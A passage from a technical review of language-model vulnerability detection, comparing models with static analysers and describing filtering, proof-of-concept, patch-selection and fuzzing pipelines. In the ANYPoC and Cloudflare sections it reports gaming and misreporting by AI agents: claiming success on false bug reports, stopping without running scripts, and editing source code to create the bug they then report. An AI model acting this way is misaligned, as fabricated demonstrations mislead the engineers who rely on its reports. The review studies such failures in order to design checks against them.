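Researchers have more often compared language models with static analysers. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, tested three of each on ten small C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection, passwords in the code and outdated libraries. The analysers used their default settings. Each model received a whole project in a single prompt. Adding up the results for the ten projects gives these totals:

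| Tool | Reports | Correct reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 87% | 21% |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 81% | 33% |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 74% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 79% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 74% | 83% |

All three models had higher recall than the analysers but somewhat lower precision than SonarQube and CodeQL. The difference in precision is uncertain because SonarQube made only 15 reports. Snyk Code, which combines rules with machine learning, was closer to the models on both measures.

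In the paper's own averages, SonarQube's precision is 57% and GPT-4.1's is 76%, the reverse of their order in the totals. Gnieciak and Szandala calculated precision separately for each project and counted it as zero when a tool reported nothing, as SonarQube did on four projects. Reporting nothing on a vulnerable project is a failure of recall, but it doesn't give anyone a false alarm to check, so the totals describe a developer's experience better.

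The models raised some false alarms by flagging libraries as outdated when the projects used the latest versions. A model has no information about releases that came after its training data, but an analyser can check a current list. The models also identified the right file but always gave the wrong location within it.

Gnieciak and Szandala don't report the overlap between tools, but their results for each project show that CodeQL found at most five of the eight vulnerabilities GPT-4.1 missed. Adding CodeQL to GPT-4.1 would therefore have raised the number of vulnerabilities found from 55 to at most 60, while adding GPT-4.1 to CodeQL would have raised it from 21 to at least 55.

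This matters for the recommendation to use models for a broad early search and rule-based analysers for "high-assurance verification". A team that kept only the reports CodeQL confirmed would lose at least 34 of GPT-4.1's 55 correct ones. When an analyser misses two thirds of the vulnerabilities, its failure to confirm a report can't count as evidence against that report.

Each project had at most ten files and about 5,000 characters, so a model could read the whole project at once, which it can't do with a large codebase. The three models are also out of date.

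### A newer test on artificial flaws

In *AI-Assisted Code Review and Quality Assurance*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Saher (2026) tested newer models on Java code from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of artificial examples. She chose 19 categories of vulnerability, with five vulnerable and five safe programs in each. She removed comments and replaced descriptive names so that the models couldn't use them as hints.

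SonarQube detected 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities (12%), GPT-5.5 detected 79 (83%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 85 (89%). Saher recorded no false alarms for any of the three.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed every example in two categories and none in the other 17. SonarQube found nothing in those two categories either, so it detected no vulnerabilities that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had missed. GPT-5.5 complemented Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly better because it could detect one of the two categories, which brings the two models' combined total to 89 or 90 vulnerabilities.

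Every tool missed the remaining category, in which a program looks up a database record by a number the user supplies without checking that the user is allowed to see it. The missing ownership check in `list_transactions` is this kind of bug. Removing names and comments may have made these bugs harder to recognise, because little was left to show that a record belonged to anyone. The result doesn't mean that models can't find such flaws, since Unit 42's model-based system NOVA reported missing permission checks in complete projects.

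In an earlier test on the same collection, reported in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024), CodeQL had the best precision (94%) and GPT-4 the best recall. The analysers were much cheaper and faster than the language models. According to Saher, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could not correctly identify four of the categories. The two newer models she tested each identified two of those four.

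The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds, because a report counted as false only if it named the vulnerability the safe program was meant to avoid. SonarQube sometimes reported other problems in safe programs, and Saher still counted those programs as correctly passed. She also notes that the safe versions contain explicit repairs, which are easier to recognise than protections scattered across a real application.

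Her other experiment, on real open-source code, did produce false alarms. It was about design problems that make code hard to maintain, such as a class with too many responsibilities. Professional developers had labelled the 264 pieces of code, half of which had such a problem.

| Tool | Problems found (of 132) | False alarms (of 132) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 20 | 0 | 100% | 15% |
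| Codex 5.5 | 80 | 6 | 93% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86 | 13 | 87% | 65% |

The models' precision would be lower on code in which these problems are less common. If 100 of 1,000 pieces of code had them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same detection and false-positive rates, would correctly flag 65 pieces and wrongly flag 89, for a precision of 42%.

This comparison also favours the models, because Saher gave them definitions of the problems to look for, while SonarQube's rules only approximate those problems. As in Anthropic's informed trials, part of the models' success came from being told what to check. When Saher first asked them generally what was wrong with the code, their answers were not detailed enough to score.

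Even with definitions of the severity levels, Codex 5.5 assigned the right level to only 41% of the problems it found, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 49%. Codex 5.5 labelled only one of 23 minor problems as minor. A team that sorts reports by a model's severity ratings could easily spend its time on the wrong ones.

The wording of the prompt can also change a critic's results. When *BugScope* told a model to report a division by zero only if it had explicit evidence that the divisor could be zero, the model stopped reporting any. A comparison that uses a single prompt therefore measures one of many possible versions of the critic.

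### Closer to real applications

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used four real WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. The free edition of the analyser Semgrep found none of the four but reported 19 other issues. The model-based method found three, with a detection rate of up to 63%. Four vulnerabilities are too few to estimate either method's recall, and the paper notes that Semgrep might do better with other rules. But the result suggests that the analysers' low recall isn't limited to artificial examples.

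The comparison closest to everyday generated code comes from a company that sells one of the tools tested. Chaddha and Cao, in *AI code review has come a long way*, had coding agents build three web applications and then ran four security tools on them. They confirmed 74 vulnerabilities. Their company's Neo, which reads the code and tests the running application, found 66, and Claude Code found about 40 by only reading the code. The other two tools, both traditional scanners, found none of the 21 most serious vulnerabilities, which mostly involved missing rules about permissions and workflows.

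One of these flaws was in a banking application. A customer could dispute a small payment, request a far larger refund, and receive it. No line of the code looks dangerous, but trying the request on the running application immediately exposes the flaw.

Chaddha and Cao ran Neo and Claude Code on the same model, so running the application may well explain part of the difference. But Neo also had a longer prompt and could take several hours. Their own staff decided which findings were real, and they give the total reviewed as both 112 and 115. An independent team could repeat the experiment with equal time, equally detailed prompts, and reviewers who don't know which tool made each report.

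## Pipelines that filter and confirm reported bugs

Neo, the tool that Chaddha and Cao tested, checked suspected flaws on the running application and found more flaws than Claude Code did by reading the code. A pipeline can make such a check routine by having one method report possible bugs and another examine each report before a person sees it. In some pipelines, a static analyser reports possible bugs and a language model discards the reports it classifies as false. In others, a model reports possible bugs and the next step tries to trigger each one.

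### A model that discards an analyser's alarms

*ZeroFalse* (2025) tested nine models as filters and gives an example of a false alarm that a model could dismiss. Taint analysis, which tracks untrusted text through a program, reported that a visitor's text could reach an SQL query through a list. Recognising that the alarm was false required working out what the program did with the list.

Suppose an analyser makes 500 reports, of which 50 are real. A model reads each one with the surrounding code, keeps 90% of the real reports and discards 80% of the false ones.

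| | Before the filter | After the filter | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| False reports | 450 | 90 | 360 |
| Precision | 10% | 33% | |

Precision more than triples, yet two thirds of the remaining reports are still false. The general rule is easiest to state as a ratio of real to false reports:

$$\frac{\text{real}}{\text{false}}\text{ after} = \frac{\text{real}}{\text{false}}\text{ before} \times \frac{\text{share of real reports kept}}{\text{share of false reports kept}}$$

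Here the ratio rises from 1:9 to 1:2, because 0.9/0.2 is 4.5. The same filter would lift an analyser with 50% precision to 82%.

Whether the filter is worth losing five real bugs depends on how much harm they would do. Using Tencent's estimates of ten minutes to inspect a real alarm and twenty for a false one, inspecting all 500 reports takes 158 hours, while inspecting the 135 left after filtering takes about 38. The filter therefore saves roughly 24 hours per lost bug. That is worthwhile if the lost bugs cause minor crashes, but not if one leads to a break-in that takes 100 hours to clean up. But a team with only 38 hours would find 45 real bugs with the filter and about 12 without it, because it would get through only about a quarter of the unfiltered reports.

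The lost bugs are also hard to notice because they make up only five of the 365 discarded reports. A random sample of 100 discarded reports would include none of the five about 20% of the time.

### Two tests of such filters

*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) describes AdaTaint, which uses a language model both before and after the analysis. Beforehand, the model uses function names, documentation and change history to identify which functions bring in untrusted data and which could do damage with it. Afterwards, a small classifier decides which alarms to discard, using a language model's numerical summary of the code and facts such as the length of the path the data takes.

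Lin tested AdaTaint on the 64,099 artificial programs of the Juliet Test Suite and on more than 12,000 tasks from SV-COMP, a competition for program-checking tools.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser alone | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| With the filter only | 82.9% | 67.5% |
| With the model's extra rules only | 68.4% | 76.2% |
| With both | 84.3% | 75.4% |

If all four rows describe the same programs, the filter removed 60% to 68% of the false alarms and 1% to 5% of the real ones. That is a better trade-off than in the example above, but the numbers need independent confirmation. Lin claims in the abstract an 11.2% improvement in recall over existing tools, but AdaTaint's measured recall was 4.1 percentage points above the plain analyser's and 0.6 to 4.5 points above that of the other systems compared. The classifier was also trained on labelled alarms, and Lin does not explain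 how these were kept separate from the test programs. Juliet contains many variants of the same program, so any overlap would make the filter look better than it is.

Yarema, Zagorodna and colleagues (2026), in *Research on a hybrid approach to detecting software code vulnerabilities*, ran a much smaller test. They assembled ten pieces of C# code with several vulnerabilities merged into many of them, and tried the Roslyn analysers, the model DeepSeek V3, and DeepSeek V3 with Roslyn's report in its prompt. Adding up their results gives these totals:

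| Method | Vulnerabilities found (of 32) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Roslyn | 27 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 with Roslyn's report | 30 | 2 |

The combination did best on both counts. It could find more than Roslyn because the model could report flaws Roslyn had missed as well as reject those it had flagged. However, merging the two separate lists would have found 29 to 32 vulnerabilities, with five to eight false alarms, so the clearer benefit of the combination was fewer false alarms.

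In the ninth piece of code, Roslyn found all three vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms. When the model made the final decision, it reported two of the vulnerabilities and one false alarm. This is only one case, but it shows that a filter can reject a correct report. The test also provides little evidence about filtering noisy analysers, since 27 of Roslyn's 30 reports were correct before any filtering.

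A pure filter also can't find anything that the analyser missed. CodeQL found a third of the vulnerabilities in Gnieciak and Szandala's projects. A filter that kept 90% of its correct reports would leave 30% of the vulnerabilities reported, and the missing ownership check in `list_transactions` would still go unreported.

### From a claim to a demonstration

When a model reports a bug, a proof of concept can replace a second reviewer's opinion. Outside firms confirmed over 90% of the Mythos Preview findings they reviewed. They also tried to reproduce the bugs, but that takes skilled people a lot of time. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automated this.

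If you ask a single coding agent to prove a bug, such as a critic's claim that `list_transactions` leaves out the oldest transactions, it tends to produce something that only looks like a proof. ANYPoC therefore divides the job among several agents.

1. An agent compares the claim with the code and decides what would count as evidence. Here, it would find the line that calculates the offset and note that page 1 ought to contain transaction 1. It can reject the claim at this point. One real report claimed that Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, broke a rule of the language Rust by copying zero bytes from an empty pointer. The agent looked up two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report.
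2. Another agent writes a proof of concept, runs it and revises it until the bug appears or the agent gives up. For the bank, this could be a script that creates an account with 25 transactions and requests page 1. The agent must then run the finished script again and save the output, because agents sometimes stop without having run it properly.
3. A checking agent receives the script and the saved output, but not the reasoning behind them. It works out which signal would reveal the bug, copies the script into a clean workspace and runs it there. It has instructions to trust its own run over the saved output, and to ask whether a real user or attacker could cause the same situation.

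One reported bug was that a program stored a 64-bit number in 32 bits. The checking agent ran the proof of concept under several settings and rejected it because no run produced a sanitizer error.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues list what makes a demonstration of a bug worthless. The demonstration may be a separate program that only imitates the software. For example, a script containing its own faulty copy of `list_transactions` would not show that the bank's version is faulty. A demonstration may also call internal functions or need an unrealistic setup when the bug could be triggered normally, or it may fail for a reason unrelated to the bug.

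A valid demonstration of a bug can show a slowdown instead of a crash. In Firefox, code meant to speed up the conversion of text to numbers always fell back to a slower method for certain values. The results were still correct, so ANYPoC wrote a timing script, which measured 165 milliseconds for an affected value and 5 milliseconds for an ordinary one.

### What ANYPoC accepted and rejected

The researchers paired ANYPoC with a simple model-based reporter that searched 12 large projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite, for code resembling past bugs. It produced about 2,700 reports. Three of the researchers used ANYPoC to narrow these to 121 new bugs. Developers confirmed 108 and fixed 92, and they adopted 46 of the demonstrations as permanent tests.

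To measure errors, Zhao, Yang and colleagues collected 96 real and 96 false reports. Half came from their reporter and half from other users of the same projects. They ran ANYPoC with two models and compared it with the ordinary coding agents Claude Code and Codex running on the same models.

| System | Real reports: valid demonstration | Real reports: invalid demonstration | Real reports: rejected | False reports: rejected | Cost per report |
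|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 2 | 4 | $2.42 |
| ANYPoC with Claude | 62 | 6 | 28 | 82 | $5.02 |
| Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 14 | $1.26 |
| ANYPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 92 | $2.61 |

The ordinary agents claimed success for nearly every report, true or not. Claude Code claimed to demonstrate 92 of the 96 false ones. Running Claude Code twice brought its cost close to ANYPoC's and raised its valid demonstrations to 56, but left people with 366 demonstrations to inspect, compared with 82 for ANYPoC.

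Half of these reports were real, a far higher share than is usual in a critic's raw output. By February 2026, the reporter had made 1,214 reports, and the researchers counted 48 (4%) as real. If 40 of 1,000 reports were real and the error rates stayed the same, the Claude version would produce about 168 demonstrations, 26 of them valid (15%), and the Codex version would produce about 66, 25 of them valid (38%). Either version would save people most of the work, but someone would still have to examine each demonstration.

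ANYPoC's rejections are less reassuring. It rejected 28 or 33 of the 96 real reports, about three in ten. It did worse on bugs that other people had reported, producing valid demonstrations for only 24 or 26 of 48. These bugs are the fairer test because ANYPoC's earlier results affected which reports came from the researchers' own reporter. ANYPoC had already rejected the false ones, and the researchers presumably knew of many of the real ones only because ANYPoC had demonstrated them.

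On average, the agent that reads the code rejected 72% of the false reports that ANYPoC caught, before any demonstration. Much of the filtering therefore still relies on one model judging another's claim, which can fail in the same way as a filter on an analyser's alarms.

### Merging is not confirming

Raw counts can make a pipeline look more selective than it is. Theori's own report, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, describes a scan of 28 agent-built applications that began with 8,827 detections and ended with 434 vulnerabilities, a reduction of 95%. Merging duplicates left 513 distinct findings, and checking those removed only 79 more. Merging duplicates, which does not test whether a finding is a false alarm, accounts for 99% of the reduction.

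The report also contradicts itself about how Theori checked the 513 distinct findings. One passage says proofs of concept proved 434 of them exploitable, a claim Help Net Security repeated. But the list of caveats describes the same findings as "not exploit-proven" and says Theori judged them from the code without running live attacks. The cautious reading is that reviewers considered 85% of the distinct findings real, and that some of the other 79 may be real flaws that nobody managed to demonstrate.

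*Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) explains that Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, tunes its searching agents to over-report bugs so that they miss fewer. This adds noise. Models asked to find bugs reported them whether or not the code had any, and hedged findings vastly outnumbered solid ones.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a pipeline of two systems. In the first, agents map a codebase and then hunt for one kind of attack at a time, compiling and attacking pieces of the program. Ordinary code checks that the files named in a finding exist. A separate agent, which cannot report findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding. Other agents merge duplicates, revisit neglected areas and trace whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw through other projects. The second system, which runs on a different model,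 takes the surviving findings, merges duplicates again, judges whether a flaw matters in the company's setup and drafts a repair.

Cloudflare needed these checks because agents submitted invalid proofs. Some edited the source code until their attack worked, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote a test that only showed a command-execution function doing what it was designed to do. An agent must now state who the attacker is and which protection the attack defeats, and its proof must run on the unmodified code.

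| Stage at Cloudflare, June 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | 12,057 |
| After adding findings from another system | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low-risk or assigned to the wrong project | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these counts either. The candidates that dropped out before validation ended include duplicates and findings that needed manual reproduction, and Cloudflare doesn't say how many of the 7,245 its engineers found to be real. The share that validation rejects has fallen from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare credits to better information about each codebase. A more lenient validator would produce the same drop, so having people check a sample of what it accepts and rejects would help explain the drop.

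Cloudflare does not give a figure for missed bugs, but its repeated scans keep finding new ones. It also gave its bug-hunting agents access to the static analyser Semgrep, but they never used it in a month of runs. OpenAI worried that an analyser's report would distort an agent's search, but Cloudflare's agents read and ran the code instead.

### Where demonstrations fall short

Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof as fake. This keeps weak reports away from engineers, but some real flaws are very hard to demonstrate. A pipeline that required a realistic demonstration would probably have rejected the SQLite timing error that Antithesis describes, because developers could reproduce it only by adding test code.

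Sometimes an agent can't confirm a bug simply because it lacks the right equipment. Cloudflare's agents can ask for missing tools, and they did so 25,472 times across 128 projects. One needed a machine running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm its proof. When a person supplies what an agent asked for, the pipeline repeats the task, which is better than recording the failure as a false alarm.

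A demonstration can also work perfectly but show behaviour the developers intended. Developers told the ANYPoC researchers that two of the reported bugs were intended behaviour, though they did improve the documentation. In the bank's case, a script could show that Ana can read Ben's transactions. That is a serious flaw if Ben has forbidden it, but not if Ana is his accountant and the bank allows accountants to look. The script's output is the same either way, so it can't show which rule applies.

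After that, people still have to read and repair what remains. At ten minutes each, Cloudflare's 7,245 findings would take about 1,200 hours to read once. An agent drafts each repair, and a test must fail before the change and pass after it. Cloudflare still requires a person to review every repair, because a model left to itself will fix a security bug while breaking an unrelated feature. Andrew Wesie of Theori told Help Net Security that automated tools will have to do the line-by-line review, and that people should decide which threats matter, how the system is built and what the product should do.

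### Choosing among several patches

A pipeline can also run an agent on the same repair many times and pick the most promising patch using tests, a model's judgment or both. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods on SWE-bench Verified, where their agent produced 26 patches for each problem.

For the test-based choice, a model wrote new tests for the reported bug, and the pipeline ran them with the project's existing tests. For the judgment, another model read the agent's work and scored each attempt between 0 and 1.

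| How the pipeline chooses | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Model's judgment alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 patches | 64.4% |

Using either signal alone gave about 30% of the improvement possible with perfect choices. Using both gave 55%, because they fail for different reasons. For most problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests could tell the best-ranked correct patch from the best-ranked wrong one, so many patches tied. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

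The model could distinguish between tied patches, but the agent's account of its own work influenced the model's judgment. In one failed attempt, the passages that drew most of the model's attention included the agent's claim that the fix worked. When the model was given only the patch, without the account, the share of problems solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, so the account also contained useful information.

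To combine the signals, the pipeline first keeps the patches with the highest model scores, then discards those that break more existing tests than the others, and finally adds each remaining patch's model score to the number of new tests it passes. In the invented example below, the pipeline keeps the top three of four patches, none of which breaks an existing test.

| Patch | New tests passed | Model's score | Combined score |
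|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.80 | 8.80 |
| B | 8 | 0.60 | 8.60 |
| C | 9 | 0.20 | excluded |
| D | 5 | 0.95 | 5.95 |

Selecting by tests alone would give patch C, perhaps because of a faulty test, and selecting by the model's score alone would give D, perhaps because of a persuasive explanation, but combining the two gives A. Among the patches that remain, the model's score only breaks ties, because it always counts for less than one test.

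Neither signal is always stronger. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compared generated tests with a checklist that one model wrote after exploring the codebase and another model applied to each patch. Choosing among 16 patches per problem with the tests gave a correct patch on 33.6% of problems for one agent and 49.0% for another, compared with 40.6% and 54.2% with the checklist. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model that predicts test results without running the tests raised the share of solved problems from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. The judging model from R2E-Gym reached 59.4% in the same comparison, but it was less than half the size.

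Later pipelines still combine tests with model scores. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies one in which a model scores 16 candidate patches and keeps half. Existing and generated tests then narrow these down, and the model's scores decide among the rest. With the agent DeepSWE-Preview, this pipeline solved 59.26% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. But checking the patches took about 1.04 million tokens per problem, compared with about 850,000 for writing all 16.

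LatentSift makes the initial cut using numbers that the agent's model already computed internally while working, so no model has to reread everything. It compares these numbers with those from past attempts that succeeded or failed. This reduced the tokens used for checking to 392,000, while the share of solved problems rose to 60.06%. The increase is about four problems out of 500, too few to show that the choices improved, but the reduction in tokens is large.

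Choosing the best patch is easier than deciding whether any patch is good enough to use. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that a judging model can improve the choice without being accurate or well calibrated. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model scored 180 attempts at tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Small differences may be enough to rank attempts, but a score of 0.52 gives a developer little reason to accept a patch. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, all 26 patches were wrong for 36% of the problems, and the pipeline still chose one.

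## Pipelines in which a model states the rule and a tool searches for violations

A model can also write a general rule that the code should obey and leave a tool to search for an input that breaks it, rather than judge one report or patch at a time as in the pipelines above. For instance, after reading the bank's specification, the model might propose the rule from the earlier Hypothesis example, that all pages from `list_transactions`, joined in order, equal the full list. Random inputs then expose the wrong offset, which a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss.

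The model doesn't have to calculate expected results, which models often get wrong, and the tool can search for violations without information about the program's purpose. Any violation the tool finds proves that the code breaks the rule. The rule itself may be wrong, but somebody at the bank can check it without reading the code.

### Rules drawn from documentation

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) tried this on 100 popular Python packages in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, takes one module at a time. It reads the documentation, the source code and the calls to each function, then proposes a few rules that the code is supposed to follow. It writes each rule as a Hypothesis test and runs it.

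A test can fail because the code is wrong, the rule is wrong, or the inputs include some that the function was never meant to handle. The agent goes through a list of questions about each failure and rewrites the test if it decides the test is at fault. If it decides the bug is real, it writes a report with a short script that reproduces the failure.

One of the bugs it found closely resembles the one in `list_transactions`. A function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service splits a dictionary into chunks, and the agent proposed that the chunks should add up to the original dictionary. They didn't, because the function returned the first chunk every time. The agent also found that a NumPy function that samples from a distribution without negative values sometimes returned negative numbers. The maintainers of both projects merged a fix.

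The agent wrote 984 reports on 933 modules. Two of the researchers independently judged a sample of 50 reports and agreed only modestly more often than chance (κ = 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After discussing their differences, they considered 56% of the sample valid and 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers.

The true share of valid reports may be lower than 56%, because the sample came from the 80% of reports that the model had scored highest. If the remaining fifth contained no real bugs, the share among all 984 would be 45%. Maaz and colleagues calculated a cost of $9.93 per valid bug by applying the 56% to every report. At 45%, the cost would be about $12.40. Neither figure includes the time people would spend checking reports. At ten minutes per report, checking all of them would take 164 hours, which would cost more than the model did at any wage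 above about $33 an hour.

Ranking the reports helps a good deal. The model scored each one out of 15, and 18 of the 21 with full marks were valid (86%). But a team that read only those 21 would see only about 4% of the valid reports, even on the lower estimate of about 440 in total.

### Assertions that a fuzzer attacks

If a model reviews a function and finds nothing wrong, its reasons are usually lost when the conversation ends. Code-Augur, which produced the 34% to 370% improvement mentioned earlier, makes the model write those reasons into the program. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats.

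1. The model first describes the threat: what an attacker controls, which parts of the program matter and which failures are out of scope. In Little CMS, the attacker controls a colour profile, a file that describes how a device represents colours.
2. It then reviews the code. If a piece looks faulty, the model flags it. If it looks safe, the model adds an assertion that states why. Here, the number of colour channels in the pixel format has to equal the number in the colour space, and a function appears to check this.
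3. A fuzzer tries to break the assertion. The checking function accepts one special format without comparing the numbers, so a crafted profile can declare 13 channels where the colour space has one.
4. The model examines the violation. If it reveals a security problem, the model investigates further. If the behaviour is harmless, the model corrects the assertion and the fuzzer tries again.
5. Before reporting a bug, the system must trigger it from outside the program, as an attacker would. In Little CMS, a later function reads 13 channels from a block of four bytes, and AddressSanitizer detects the illegal access.

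The broken assertion is much easier to reach than the crash, which requires the same bad profile to get through several more steps. For some numerical rules, the fuzzer also measures how close an input came to breaking the rule. For example, gpsd, which reads data from satellite receivers, had room for 184 satellites. A packet with a satellite count of 180 comes closer to breaking that limit than one with a count of ten, so the fuzzer keeps it. Coverage alone might not distinguish the two packets, just as it didn't help with slice numbers in FFmpeg.

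Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code and with Atlantis, which combines fuzzers with language models and won a competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA. One benchmark consisted of 39 vulnerabilities that the competition's organisers had planted. The other had 24 real ones that became public between February and April 2026. Each system could spend four hours and $100 per task. These are the combined results with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

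| System | Known bugs found (of 63) | Other bugs found | Average cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur | 41 | 76 | $45.41 |
| Claude Code | 42 | 38 | $16.04 |
| Atlantis (could not run on two known bugs) | 34 | 31 | $73.90 |

Code-Augur did no better than Claude Code on the known bugs. Its whole advantage came from additional bugs, and 37 of those 76 were in four versions of gpsd. The researchers told bugs apart by where the program failed, so one mistake that causes failures in several places can count several times. When gpsd is excluded from the second benchmark, Claude Code found 33 bugs and Code-Augur found 19, although 24 of the 33 were in a single library. Code-Augur's lead was spread more widely across the competition's tasks, where it found additional bugs in 16 of the 23 tasks and Claude Code found them in nine, combining the runs with both models tested.

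The 370% figure comes from a comparison with Atlantis running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found only ten bugs on the second benchmark. The 34% figure comes from a comparison with Claude Code on the first benchmark, with both tools using Sonnet, and is a better measure of what the method adds to a capable agent. Across both benchmarks, Code-Augur with Sonnet found 46% more bugs than Claude Code but cost nearly three times as much. Repeated runs of Claude Code might have closed some of that gap.

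Code-Augur found 117 bugs, 45 of them through broken assertions, 18 through ordinary crashes and 54 through the model's own review. Luo and colleagues credited each bug to the part of the system that found it. They didn't run the system without assertions, so it might have found some of the 45 anyway.

The benchmarks don't measure the false-alarm rate, because they count only inputs that make the program fail through an approved entry point. In a separate search of seven projects, the researchers checked every candidate by hand and reported 22 new vulnerabilities. Developers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them. The researchers don't say how many candidates they rejected.

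### Review comments that tell a fuzzer where to look

A model can also guide a fuzzer without stating the correct result. *Following Dragons* (Luu, Pasdar and colleagues, 2026) describes EyeQ, a system that draws this guidance from code review comments by developers of the programming language PHP. EyeQ picks out comments about possible security problems, finds the function each one concerns and adds a line there that reports a value to the fuzzer. The fuzzer then treats certain changes in that value as progress, even if the program runs no new code.

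In one discussion, the developers debated how to stop a PHP fiber from outgrowing its stack. A fiber is a piece of a program that can pause and resume, and its stack is its own block of memory. The function that reads the stack-size setting runs the same code for nearly every accepted value, so coverage did little to steer the fuzzer toward unusual ones. After one of the researchers added a line that reported the size, the fuzzer found a malformed setting that passed PHP's check and made the stack overflow. Years of continuous fuzzing of PHP had missed this bug.

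| Who chose the functions and added the lines | Versions of PHP | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary fuzzing) | 34 | 7 |
| A researcher | 34 | 31 |
| A researcher chose, a model added the lines | 34 | 24 |
| A model did both | 99 | 47 |

The fully automatic pipeline found the most crashes because it fuzzed almost three times as many versions, each for 24 hours. Per version, it found about half as many crashes as fuzzing with the researcher's annotations did. The researcher, a doctoral student new to PHP's code, could connect only 37 of 117 security comments to a function, while the model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) connected 101 of the 135 that it considered relevant. The model chose the same function as the student for 18 of the student's 37 comments. The student may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed.

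On comments from late 2025, the automatic version found 30 crashes and ordinary fuzzing found 11, but only two of the 30 were previously unknown bugs. Luu and colleagues also moved the student's annotations to the latest version of PHP, fuzzed it for four months and found 41 new bugs, all of which PHP's maintainers confirmed. They don't report running an ordinary fuzzer for the same four months, so it isn't clear how many of the 41 depended on the annotations.

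EyeQ counts only crashes as failures, so a poor annotation wastes computing time but can't create a false rule. For the same reason, EyeQ would miss the wrong offset in `list_transactions`, even if a reviewer had raised a concern about page numbers and the model had found the right line.

### Fuzzing generated code

The systems above searched existing software, most of it written by people. SAFuzz, by Yang and colleagues, tests Java solutions that a model wrote for 96 programming puzzles. A model works out from each puzzle which inputs are allowed, such as lists of up to a million numbers. It then writes a harness that favours demanding inputs within those limits, so the fuzzer doesn't waste time on inputs the puzzle rules out.

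The harness reports a solution that crashes, takes too long, gives different answers for the same input or shows signs of overflow, such as a negative result from adding large positive numbers. These rules are general, so SAFuzz can miss a program that quickly and consistently gives a wrong answer. The researchers therefore also combined it with ChatUniTest, which writes tests with expected results.

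Of the 576 solutions used, 336 had failed the puzzles' official tests and counted as buggy. The false-alarm numbers in the table are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Method | Bugs found (of 336) | False alarms (of 240) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fuzzing time for every solution | 245 | 43 | 337 |
| SAFuzz | 226 | about 11 | 141 |
| ChatUniTest | 163 | 40 | 69 |
| ChatUniTest, then SAFuzz | 267 | 11 (doubtful) | 148 |

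SAFuzz found 104 bugs that ChatUniTest missed, and ChatUniTest found 41 that SAFuzz missed. Together they reached 79.5% recall, slightly below the 83% expected if their misses were independent. The mix of bugs favours fuzzing because some prompts included deliberate requests for slow algorithms or deep recursion.

The 11 false alarms in the last row don't fit the procedure described in the paper. The combination first runs ChatUniTest and sets aside every solution it flags, so the final count should include ChatUniTest's 40 false alarms. Either the accuracy figure is wrong or the researchers did something they don't describe. This doesn't affect the gain in recall, but anyone reading the reports would want to know whether to expect 11 false alarms or at least 40.

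SAFuzz raised fewer false alarms than equal fuzzing mainly because its classifier skipped 198 of the 240 clean solutions. It flagged about a quarter of the 42 clean solutions it fuzzed. Some of the flagged solutions may contain real bugs that the official tests miss.

### Proving a rule for every input

A search that finds no violation doesn't show that none exists. The number of possible files under 64 MB has over 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof can cover all of them, and proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean check every step mechanically, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

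Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. Claude turned fuzzing harnesses from OSS-Fuzz into mathematical specifications and proved those specifications for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof covers every input under 64 MB and addresses whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

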